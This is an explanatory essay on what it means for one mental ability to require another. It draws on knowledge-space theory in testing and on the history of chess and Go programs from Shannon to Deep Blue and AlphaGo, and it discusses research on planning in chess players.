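# Which Mental Abilities Require Which: Mistaken Assumptions in the History of Artificial Intelligence

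## What it means for one ability to require another

One ability requires another if no person or machine can have the first without the second. Claims of this kind appear throughout the history of artificial intelligence (AI), usually as predictions that a machine able to do one thing would have to be able to do another. In the most famous one, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that programs able to beat anyone at chess would have to be "programs of general intelligence". As Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, a machine "built on the narrowest possible principles" later proved him wrong. The phrase "have to" in such predictions can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

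An ability is the capacity of a person or machine to do a stated kind of task to a stated standard. Without a stated standard, "plays chess" describes both a child who knows how the pieces move and a world champion, yet a claim about what chess requires may be true of the champion's play and false of the child's. For AI systems, the standard often comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. Many of these systems are now large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

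### Four meanings of "have to"

Sometimes one ability requires another because the first task includes the second. Anyone who can play a complete legal game of chess can make a legal first move, because that move is part of the game. Similarly, anyone who can multiply any two whole numbers can multiply 7 by 8, because that is one of the cases. These claims follow from what the tasks are, so no discovery about brains or computers could overturn them.

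One ability can seem to require another because the only known method for the first uses the second. In *Prerequisites for Growth*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, explains why children's skills grow in steps by comparing them to a house. He first says that building the walls before the roof is "inherent in the enterprise", but a paragraph later he notes that a builder could use temporary scaffolding to put up the roof first and add the walls afterwards. The roof needs something to hold it up, but walls seem to be the only option until someone thinks of scaffolding. Minsky concludes that in psychology we can "never be absolutely sure" what a skill's prerequisites are.

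If winning at chess requires general intelligence, it does so in this sense. Nothing in the rules of chess involves talking about poetry or understanding a news story, so the task does not contain general intelligence. Someone could still hold that no method, known or unknown, would win without it. That claim is much stronger than "we know of no other method", and it needs an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet. Usually people can support only the weaker claim.

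A third meaning is that people who have one ability usually have the other. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990), in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, give the example of a student who can name five of the nine judges of the US Supreme Court. That student most likely also knows who the vice president is, so an examiner can skip that question. They note that the two are not logically related. Presumably people learn both by following the news. Their arithmetic example is a little more deceptive. They are confident that any student who can solve a certain word problem about three people's ages, which requires taking fractions of small numbers, can also multiply 378 by 605. They are probably right about students, but solving the ages problem doesn't involve any three-digit multiplication.

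The last meaning is that learners acquire one ability before the other. Babies mostly crawl before they walk, but some walk without crawling first. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States, with visits every month in the first year of life and every two months in the second. It recorded six milestones, and about 90% of the children reached five of them in a common order. Excluding the earliest and latest 1% of children, hands-and-knees crawling began between 5.2 and 13.5 months and walking alone between 8.2 and 17.6 months. However, 4.3% of the children never crawled on hands and knees, and *Potential environmental factors influencing the occurrence of bottom shuffling in ordinary infants* confirms that some infants walk without any earlier creeping or crawling.

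Crawling may still benefit babies. *Association between infant crawling characteristics and fundamental movement skill development* links too little crawling in infancy to weaker movement skills at preschool age, with the caveat that the link does not establish a cause. Even if it did, it would show that crawling helps children develop these skills, not that they must crawl to develop them.

Evidence of company or order, however much of it there is, does not establish containment or method, and so does not add up to a requirement. Two abilities can keep company because a third thing produces both, as when reading newspapers teaches people to name both judges and vice presidents. One ability can come before another because a syllabus puts it first, or because muscles strengthen at a certain age. For example, children learn to tie their shoes before they learn to drive, but driving does not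 require the ability to tie shoes.

If one task contains another, everyone who can do the larger task can also do the smaller one, so the two abilities will occur together in every population. But abilities that occur together in one population may not do so in another. American students who can name the nine Supreme Court justices can usually name the vice president too. A one-line computer program can print the justices' names and contain no other information. The pattern among students was real, but it doesn't apply to the program, which got its list in a different way.

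One ability is a prerequisite for a second if no person, animal or machine can have the second without the first, in a stated sense of "cannot". If the second task includes the first, "cannot" is permanent. If only the known methods for the second task use the first, "cannot" means "cannot by any method we have now", and the claim holds only as of a given date. The fact that two abilities occur together, or that one appears before the other, is not enough to show that either requires the other.

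### Both, or either

A dependency graph is a convenient way to set out a group of such claims. It has one point for each ability and an arrow from each prerequisite to the ability that needs it. Each arrow rules out every combination that includes an ability without its prerequisite. Five abilities with no arrows between them allow 32 combinations, since a person may have or lack each one. In a first sketch for their five arithmetic problems, Falmagne and colleagues draw arrows from problem 1 to problem 2, from 2 to 4, and from both 2 and 3 to 5, which leaves only 10 combinations. According to this diagram, nobody can solve only problems 1, 3 and 5, because being able to solve problem 5 requires being able to solve problem 2.

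Plain arrows can't show alternative prerequisites, which are two or more abilities of which any one is enough. When two arrows point at the same ability, the reader takes them to mean that it needs both prerequisites, but often either one is enough. Falmagne and colleagues gave up their first model because of one such example, solving three linear equations in three unknowns. A student who can do this may know how to use determinants, invert a matrix, or add and subtract the equations until the unknowns drop out one by one. The student may know any mixture of these methods, and an examiner can't tell which from the correct answer alone.

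The difference is easiest to see with three abilities, leaving matrices aside for the moment: using determinants (*a*), adding and subtracting equations (*b*) and solving the equations (*c*). A person or a machine might have any of eight combinations of these abilities.

| Abilities present | Possible if *c* needs *a* and *b*? | Possible if *c* needs *a* or *b*? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
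| *a* | yes | yes |
| *b* | yes | yes |
| *a*, *b* | yes | yes |
| *c* | no | no |
| *a*, *c* | no | yes |
| *b*, *c* | no | yes |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | yes | yes |

"*c* needs *a* and *b*" leaves five of the eight combinations open, and "*c* needs *a* or *b*" leaves seven. Suppose somebody has *a* and *c* but lacks *b*, such as a student who solves the equations by determinants and has never learned any other method. That student refutes "*c* needs *a* and *b*" but not "*c* needs *a* or *b*". Only somebody who had *c* and neither *a* nor *b* could refute the second claim.

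The difference between "and" and "or" claims grows with the number of possible prerequisites. Adding matrices back gives three possible prerequisites and sixteen combinations of abilities present or absent. A claim that all three are needed allows nine of the sixteen, while a claim that any one is enough to meet the requirement allows fifteen. An "or" claim with many possible prerequisites is therefore much safer than the corresponding "and" claim, because it rules out far fewer combinations.

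People tend to move from one claim to the other without noticing. Suppose a teacher's students all learned both determinants and elimination. Every student the teacher has seen succeed had *a*, *b* and *c* together, so the teacher might sincerely report that solving the equations takes both methods. But the table has a "yes" in each column for that combination, so the teacher's experience fits both claims equally well.

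### Knowledge spaces

The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne worked out the theory of this in order to test students. They thought ordinary test scores were far too coarse. The SAT, a test for admission to American colleges, places everyone on a scale from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, and two students with the same score may be able to solve quite different problems. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) proposed describing a student by the full set of problems the student can solve, which they call the student's knowledge state. A subject such as algebra has a family of possible knowledge states, and we can tell from that family which problems depend on which others.

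The family of possible states is closed under union if, for any two states in it, the state containing everything in either one is also possible. It is closed under intersection if, for any two states in it, the state containing only what they share is also possible.

In 1937 the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff published a theorem that implies a one-to-one correspondence between families with both properties and simple prerequisite relations. A relation is simple if each ability has a single fixed set of prerequisites and requirements chain, so that if *c* needs *b* and *b* needs *a*, then *c* needs *a*. The family that corresponds to a relation contains every combination in which each ability comes with all its prerequisites. The relation that corresponds to a family has an arrow from one ability to another whenever every combination in the family that includes the second also includes the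 first.

If prerequisites are simple, the possible sets of abilities are closed under intersection. Suppose two people each have all the prerequisites for everything they can do. Because each ability's prerequisites are fixed, both people have the prerequisites for every ability they share. The set of shared abilities therefore contains every prerequisite of its members, so it is a possible set.

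This argument assumes that an ability's prerequisites are fixed, so it fails when there are alternatives. In the table, *c* needs *a* or *b*, so {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} are both possible. Their only common element is *c*, but {*c*} is impossible. This is the case of the two students, one of whom got to *c* by determinants and the other by elimination. The method for recovering the arrows fails too. It draws no arrow from *a* to *c*, because {*b*, *c*} includes *c* without *a*, and none from *b* to *c* for the same reason. The resulting diagram has no arrows, so it allows all eight combinations and loses the one real constraint, that *c* needs *a* or *b*.

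So Doignon and Falmagne drop closure under intersection and keep closure under union. A knowledge space is a family of states that is closed under union and includes "can do nothing" and "can do everything". Doignon and Falmagne (2015) remark in passing in their survey *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* that closure under intersection "does not make good pedagogical sense". Falmagne and colleagues argued for closure under union by saying that if a group of people spent long enough together, one of them might conceivably learn everything the group knows. That seems reasonable for students, but less obviously so for neural networks, which can lose an old ability while learning a new one.

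Instead of single arrows, a knowledge space gives each ability a list of minimal sets of prerequisites, any one of which is enough. In one example from the 2015 survey, a student can reach an item through *d*, through *a* and *c* together, or through *c* and *e* together. Computer scientists already had diagrams called AND/OR graphs, which mark whether a point needs all of its inputs or any one of them. The 1985 paper proved that knowledge spaces correspond one-to-one with a certain kind of AND/OR graph.

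Finding alternative prerequisites requires asking about several abilities at once. Falmagne and colleagues build their first draft of a space by interviewing experienced teachers, and the obvious question is whether a student who fails one problem will certainly fail another. In the revised version of their example, problem 2 requires problem 1 or problem 3. A teacher asked whether failing problem 1 entails failing problem 2 will say no, and will say the same about problem 3. The teacher will say yes only when asked whether failing *both* 1 and 3 entails failing 2. Anyone who checks abilities two at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that problem 2 has no prerequisites.

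The resulting diagrams record which states students are in after going through school. That is the third meaning of "have to", with some of the fourth mixed in. The 2015 survey includes an example with ten kinds of problem from beginning algebra, where 34 of the 1,024 combinations are possible states. One of the ten is writing the equation of a line, given its slope and a point on it. According to the diagram, a student who can do this can also do five more basic things, plus at least two of three others: graphing a line from its equation, multiplying two binomials, and simplifying quotients that involve exponents. The graphing is no surprise, but nobody uses a quotient of exponents to write the equation of a line, and a student who had never met one could still learn to write the equation. Falmagne and colleagues are open about what the diagrams record and attach no theory of the mind to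 their states.

The theory works very well for students. ALEKS, a web-based teaching system built on it, uses a student's state to list what that student is ready to learn next. Doignon and Falmagne estimate from hundreds of thousands of assessments that a student has about a 93% chance of learning an item from the list. Patterns in which abilities occur together and in what order they are learned are excellent guides as long as the next learner resembles the earlier ones. Chess programs and language models did not learn the way these students did, so the same patterns may not hold for them.

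### Why one counterexample is enough

An arrow from *a* to *c* is a claim about every case: nothing has *c* without *a*. One thing that has *c* and lacks *a* makes the claim false, and the arrow has to go. Psychologists call such a case a dissociation. (They set special store by the double dissociation, a pair of cases in opposite directions, which removes the arrows both ways.)

No comparable observation can show that one ability requires another. A system with *a*, *b* and *c* could exist whether *c* requires both *a* and *b*, either one, or neither, so finding a thousand such systems does not help to choose among the three. Testing whether *c* requires *a* means examining systems that lack *a*, since one of them might have *c*. If every system examined so far has *a*, the claim has not been tested.

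Observing that two abilities occur together provides some limited information about whether one requires the other. Suppose a researcher draws 300 systems at random from those that have *c* and finds that all 300 have *a*. By a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of cases), the researcher can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of that population lacks *a*. This doesn't show that a system cannot have *c* without *a*, and it applies only to the population sampled. Similarly, a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, measures only how closely abilities are correlated among the people or machines tested, however strong the factor is.

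A single counterexample can show that one ability does not require another, but only if it is real, and false ones are common. Falmagne and colleagues treat a student's answers as a noisy sign of the student's state, because students make careless errors and lucky guesses. Suppose 1,000 students have solved a hard problem and can all do the easier one it depends on. If each has a 5% chance of slipping on the easy one, about 50 of them will appear to have mastered the hard problem without it. For this reason, when Falmagne and colleagues tested their five-problem space on 497 high school students, they fitted a model that included error rates instead of removing an arrow as soon as one student's answers contradicted it. Machines produce false counterexamples for other reasons. A language model may score well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data, in which case it never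 had *c*. Or it may fail a test of *a* because it gave the right answer in a format the scoring program did not accept.

When the counterexample survives this sort of checking, people who believed in the arrow seldom abandon the claim entirely. They say that *c* needs either *a* or another thing that nobody had thought of, and they are often right, as Minsky was about the scaffolding. But each added alternative makes the claim rule out less. In the extreme case, the claim is that *c* needs *a*, *b*, or something else, which is compatible with all eight rows of the table.

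## Chess as a test of general intelligence

Hofstadter's guess about chess did not have this weakness, because it ruled out any program that could beat everyone at chess and do nothing else. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

People drew conclusions about minds from chess machines long before there were computers. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a robed figure that seemed to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe concluded correctly in 1836 that a man was hiding inside, but one of his reasons was bad. He thought a real machine would always win, and the Turk sometimes lost. The mathematician Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that Poe had assumed a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally.

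### Who claimed what

Shannon's article was the first on how to program a computer to play chess. Most of his reasons for choosing chess were practical: the rules and the goal are precise, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and a board of 64 squares suits a digital machine. He also noted that people generally believe skilful chess requires "thinking", so a machine that played well would force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

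Shannon did not say which he would choose, and he did not claim that chess requires general intelligence. He expected a computer to play "a fairly strong game" without the flexibility, imagination and learning capacity of a human mind, because it would be fast, accurate and free from laziness and nerves. He also advised against designing the machine's strategy "in our own image". In a popular article of the same year, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, he added that such a program might well beat the person who wrote it.

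Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made the best-known statement on the subject in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), written with the programmer Cliff Shaw. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would apparently have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Taken alone, the statement covers any machine that wins, whatever its method. But according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), Newell and Simon also insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued computer chess as a way to simulate human thought. A winning machine would have taught them a lot about people only if it reasoned as people do.

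Simon also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs, remembered laughing at the prediction. According to his recollection in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he had read about the program behind it and saw nothing in it like a master's play.

In a passage that Davis quotes from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this a speculation, but his reason for it came from his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion who had studied how experts differ from programs. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract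 concepts.

### The premise that failed

Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The best human players choose their moves largely by recognising a position as one of a familiar kind, which calls for a certain kind of strategy.
2. No program can match those players without the same power of recognition.
3. That power is not special to chess, so anything that has it can also use abstract concepts elsewhere, including in a conversation about poetry.
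4. Therefore a program that can beat anyone at chess has general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise about human players is well supported. Shannon already knew of an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. The premise about programs, that no method other than human-style recognition could be good enough, turned out to be false. Research on human players cannot establish a claim about every method a program might use.

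In 1979 the premise that excellent chess requires general intelligence still looked well supported, because the best programs played only as well as good amateurs. It continued to appeal to specialists long afterwards. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu et al., 1991) collected the views of a conference panel. One panelist, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written strong chess programs, expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion "for a long time to come". He added that it was easy to set up a position that would baffle even a computer a thousand times faster. The leading machine of the day, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997 at less than 300 times that speed.

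Schaeffer may well have been right about the baffling positions, but to beat Kasparov a computer only had to play well in the positions that came up. Another member of the panel, Tony Marsland, extrapolated from the falling cost of computing and made a better prediction. He thought the champion would lose an informal game within a decade and a twelve-game match within twenty-five years.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

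A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines, too many for any machine to follow, so a program has to stop partway and estimate which side is ahead.

The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. The one that Shannon gave as an illustration can be written like this:

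score = 200*k* + 9*q* + 5*r* + 3(*b* + *n*) + *p* − 0.5*w* + 0.1*m*

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The first six count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, *w* counts weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated ones), and *m* counts legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, White scores 5 − 3 = 2, and ten extra legal moves add 1. The king's 200 exceeds everything else combined, so losing the king counts as losing the game.

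The formula is crude, and it is misleading in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Programs compensate with look-ahead search. They work through the possible continuations, apply the formula to the final positions, and reason backwards. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White assumes Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. This procedure, in which one side picks the maximum and the other the minimum, is called minimax, and it works for any number of moves ahead.

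Alpha–beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Several people invented it independently in the 1950s, among them Newell, Shaw and Simon. Suppose the program has found that White's first move guarantees +1 and turns to the second. If the first reply it tries leads to −7, Black can hold White to −7 or worse, so the second move can't be better than the first and the program can skip the other two replies. If the first reply it tries to White's third move leads to −6, it can skip the other two replies there too, so it examines only five of the nine positions.

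With *b* possible moves in every position and a search *d* half-moves deep (a half-move is one turn by one player), a full search reaches *b*^*d* final positions. With ideal pruning and an even *d*, it needs only 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. Chess offers about 35 moves in a typical position, and Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, which gives these figures:

| Half-moves ahead | Full search | Time needed | Ideal pruning | Time needed |
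|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds | 86,000 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | over 500 years | 3.7 billion | 18 seconds |

Tournament players have about three minutes per move. In that time, pruning lets a machine look, at best, roughly twice as far ahead as it could without pruning. Real programs gain less, because the full saving depends on trying the best move first, and a program doesn't know which move is best before it searches. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute, with a sustained peak of 330 million.

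Deep Blue certainly won mostly through speed, or "brute force," as people often say. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the July 1997 issue of *Byte*, traces the machine back to a student project that began at 50,000 positions a second. But its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), also credit a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which made the program follow some lines much further than others. Deep Blue contained a good deal of knowledge, but all of it was about chess, and most of it was in a form useful only for scoring positions. Davis observed that the program could not have said what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

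Davis was writing after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won 4–2. He thought the program had disproved Hofstadter's prediction but that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, identifying the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. A year later an improved Deep Blue won the rematch, and Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves. Davis had allowed for that possibility. His lasting point was that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. This is very likely true, but it is a claim about the usefulness of abstraction, and Hofstadter's prediction was about which abilities chess requires.

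Later programs can beat any human player, which a narrow win over six games arguably did not prove. *The main tasks of a semiotics of artificial intelligence* gives ratings of 2,845 for Magnus Carlsen, world champion in 2019, and 3,438 for the program Stockfish 9. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the article estimates that Carlsen would not win once in a hundred matches. Despite its strength at chess, Stockfish cannot discuss other subjects, such as poetry.

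### Why AI research chose chess

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, and he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. People kept using the comparison, which refers to the fruit fly that geneticists breed to learn about heredity in general.

Researchers usually said they chose chess for its structure, as Shannon had. Ensmenger thinks this is only part of the reason, because checkers and Go also have simple rules and a clear winner. Chess had prestige, and many people took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. Many of the mathematicians who worked on it were keen players, and computer companies looked for chess players when recruiting programmers. Chess also had centuries of recorded games in a notation that was easy to convert for machines, a rating system that measured progress, and tournaments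 that the public would watch.

These advantages suited minimax well. A program built on it was easy to write, hard to break, and stronger on every new generation of hardware. Shannon had preferred programs that picked out a few promising lines, as a master does. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned this selective approach. A $100,000 prize, announced in 1980 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, narrowed the work further.

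Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced many victories but few theoretical insights. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had made the same complaint in 1997. He wrote that it was as if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". David Wilkins was more favorable on the 1991 panel. He credited chess with search techniques and other methods that had spread to the rest of AI, and thought this a good return on very little funding. The two views are closer than they seem, since Wilkins also believed that chess was becoming less useful for research and that Go would be a better subject.

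This history helps to explain why people were wrong to assume that a program would need general intelligence to win at chess. They were picturing how a person wins. Tournaments rewarded programs for winning, regardless of how they chose their moves, so hundreds of programmers spent decades looking for the easiest way to win. If there was a way that didn't require general intelligence, they were likely to find it.

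### From chess to Go

After Deep Blue's victory, some writers made the same claim about Go, the East Asian board game in which players surround territory with stones. In July 1997 the science journalist George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that if a computer defeated a human Go champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a win might take a hundred years or more.

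It was reasonable to think Go was different from chess. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so a full search six half-moves deep ends in 244 trillion positions. Ideal pruning would cut that to 31 million, which is manageable. Evaluating positions was the bigger problem. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, but the stones in Go are all alike and their value depends on the whole pattern around them. Nobody could write a good formula for this. As late as 2011, Ensmenger reported that the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs.

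DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It still searched ahead, but its evaluations came from neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its 37th move in one game, so it was not simply copying human play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play with little or no use of human games.

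The old argument fares differently here. The premise that a program needs some power of recognition held up fairly well for Go, since no program beat the best players until one had learned to judge positions by their patterns. What failed was the premise that such a power carries over to other subjects. AlphaGo could recognise a strong position better than any person could, and it could not recognise anything else. (DeepMind later used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game.)

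However, Johnson had written only of a "sign", which is a weaker claim than a requirement. The Computer History Museum presents AlphaGo's victory as an illustration of the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which has since produced language models that can discuss poetry. Anyone who took the victory as a hint that machines would soon do many other things was proved right within about seven years, because the same family of techniques turned out to work on both games and language. That is a fact about the techniques, and no one could have deduced it from the rules of Go.

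### The AI effect

"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he went on, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. (Ensmenger places the remark after the 1997 match, but the newspaper article he cites is from the year before, when Kasparov had lost a single game.)

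To some people, denying that Deep Blue showed intelligence sounds like an excuse made after losing. The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that once a program solves a problem, people stop regarding the problem as evidence of intelligence. This is known as the AI effect, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* itself includes a version of it, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If this happened with chess, Deep Blue did show intelligence and the critics changed the definition.

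The dates are partial evidence against this explanation. Shannon complained in 1950 that his own design relied too much on "brute force" and would play like an energetic beginner who had never seen a game. No chess program existed yet, so he can't have been belittling a machine's success. Newell and Simon's demand for the right reasons also dates from the 1950s. Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science", but a machine had already beaten a grandmaster by then, so his complaint might be an early case of the effect.

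Many people treated chess as a measure of general intelligence. Ensmenger says that programmers in the 1950s and 1960s assumed that skill at chess and general intelligence went together. Most of them would probably have called Deep Blue intelligent if they had seen it without being told how it worked, but the word later came to mean something narrower.

Even so, the AI effect doesn't make the prediction correct. Whether Deep Blue counts as intelligent depends on how we use the word, but it beat Kasparov and could not hold a conversation, whatever we call it. Anyone who calls it intelligent has to accept that an intelligent machine may be unable to say what checkmate is, so "intelligent" no longer implies the other abilities that made the prediction interesting.

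The charge is fairer against anyone who explains away each failure afterwards. Newell's later essay *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* lists several functions, including recognition, problem solving and the acquisition of knowledge, and holds that any intellectual work "of sufficient scope" needs them all, though systems may realise them in very different ways. On this view, chess turned out not to have enough scope. That may be correct, but unless somebody says beforehand how much scope is sufficient, every task that a narrow program masters will turn out to have had too little. Hofstadter at least said in advance what else his chess program would be able to do, so his prediction could be tested, and it turned out to be wrong.

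Hofstadter has since responded in both of the ways that Shannon described in 1950. In 1996 he kept his idea of thought and concluded that chess did not require it. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess programs. By 2023 he was changing his mind about thought itself. He said in an interview about language models that he would never have expected that "deep thinking could come out of a network that only goes in one direction". He had come to think that the human mind was less mysterious and less complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

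## Whether strong chess play requires planning

A strong chess program doesn't need general intelligence, but it might still need to plan. Planning means choosing an action by working out where possible sequences of actions would lead. For example, a chess player plans when she decides not to take a knight because she sees that she would lose a rook two moves later.

"Strong chess requires planning" could mean that a strong player has to plan at the board, or that a strong player needs a general ability to plan, which would also help with unfamiliar problems. Deep Blue was a counterexample to the second claim in 1997, since it looked ahead only in chess and could not have attempted a simple puzzle with coloured balls. The first claim is harder to test, because it holds only if no other method produces good enough moves. People, chess networks and language models choose their moves in quite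 different ways, and any of them might turn out to be an exception.

### Chess players and the Tower of London

Psychologists often measure planning with the Tower of London, a puzzle that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982 to study patients with frontal lobe damage. Three coloured balls sit on three pegs, and the person has to find the moves that turn one arrangement into another. In Shallice's version, the pegs have room for three balls, two balls and one ball, which allows only 36 arrangements. Chess is far larger, with something like 10^43 positions, but solving the puzzle involves some of the same steps: imagining a move, imagining the next one, and comparing the result with the goal.

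Josef Unterrainer and colleagues gave the puzzle to chess players and non-players in 2006. The chess players did better, especially on the harder problems, but they also spent much longer thinking before they touched a ball. The researchers wondered whether the chess players were better planners or just more motivated, so in 2011 they ran a second study with a time limit. The chess players' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) reported results for much stronger players.

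A chess player rated *R* should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated *S*. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should therefore score about 76% of the available points, and a player rated 400 above should score about 91%. The effect size in the table is the difference between the average scores of players and non-players, measured in standard deviations.

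| Study | Players' mean rating | Time limit | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unterrainer, 2006 | 1683 | no | 0.72 | 0.05 to 1.39 |
| Unterrainer, 2011 | 1809 | yes | 0.25 | −0.34 to 0.84 |
| Campitelli and colleagues | 2405 | no | 1.23 | 0.54 to 1.92 |

The two Unterrainer studies conflict less than they seem to. The interval for 2011 contains the 2006 result, so the advantage may have been present in both studies. And because planning takes time, a time limit might prevent planning as well as the extra effort.

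Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 Argentine players, including seven grandmasters and nine international masters, with 25 second-year psychology students in Buenos Aires. The players solved 97.6% of the puzzle's problems and the students solved 72.0%. This result is about 96 times as likely if chess players are better at the puzzle as it is if the two groups are equally good at it.

However, each person attempted only five problems. Of the 125 attempts in each group, the players failed three and the students 35. At least 22 of the 25 players must have had a perfect score, so the test couldn't distinguish a good planner from an excellent one, or show whether grandmasters plan better than ordinary masters. It may well have understated the gap between the groups. The students' scores varied so widely that some of them must have been perfect too.

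The comparison group is a bigger problem. The researchers matched the students to the players on age and sex, but not on intelligence or on having spent years mastering a skill. Bridge champions or physicists might beat psychology students at this puzzle too. The difference may also not have been specific to planning. Both groups took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. The gap on this test was even larger, with the players scoring 69.4% and the students 25.2%. Campitelli and colleagues expected this, because chess players also have to resist the first move that comes to mind. That may be the explanation, but the players may have done better on both tasks just because they were better at tests or tried harder.

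None of the 25 strong players did badly at the Tower of London, as we would expect if strong chess required a general ability to plan. But with so few players, up to about 12% of players at this level could still be poor planners, by the rule of thumb for zero exceptions. The study also doesn't show whether chess improves planning or good planners take up chess.

### What chess has to do with other abilities

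Larger bodies of evidence show a weaker link. Campitelli and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. In one, Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2017) combined 19 comparisons of chess players with non-players on tests of cognitive skill and found an average advantage of 0.49 standard deviations for the players. Sala's group included Campitelli's data, which had been public since 2016, so this finding is not independent support for the Tower of London result. In the other, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) found that chess skill correlated with mathematical ability (0.35), short-term memory (0.25) and verbal ability (0.19). A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation, so a strong player may well have ordinary scores.

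If chess used a general ability to plan or reason, practising chess might strengthen that ability and so improve performance on other tasks, an effect psychologists call transfer. Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons in 2016 and found an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations in mathematics, reading and other school performance. That would be a fairly large effect if chess caused it, but pupils who get chess lessons also get a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher. Unless the other pupils get something comparable, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to chess. The psychologist Angel Blanch asked in the title of a 2022 review whether the effects were real or "wishful thinking".

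Campitelli and colleagues think the gains are small because researchers have mostly measured the wrong skills. They follow a theory, dating back to Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth in 1901, that training transfers between two tasks only as far as they share elements. Chess shares very few elements with reading but shares look-ahead with the Tower of London test, so on this theory a trial of chess lessons ought to measure planning. Comparing masters with students cannot replace such a trial.

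### Recognition and look-ahead in people

In Adriaan de Groot's early experiments, the strongest chess players looked no further ahead than the weaker ones. This suggested that masters' advantage did not come from looking ahead.

In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have stored a huge number of familiar groups of three or four pieces, called chunks, rather than having better memories in general. In their account, each chunk brings to mind the moves that usually suit it.

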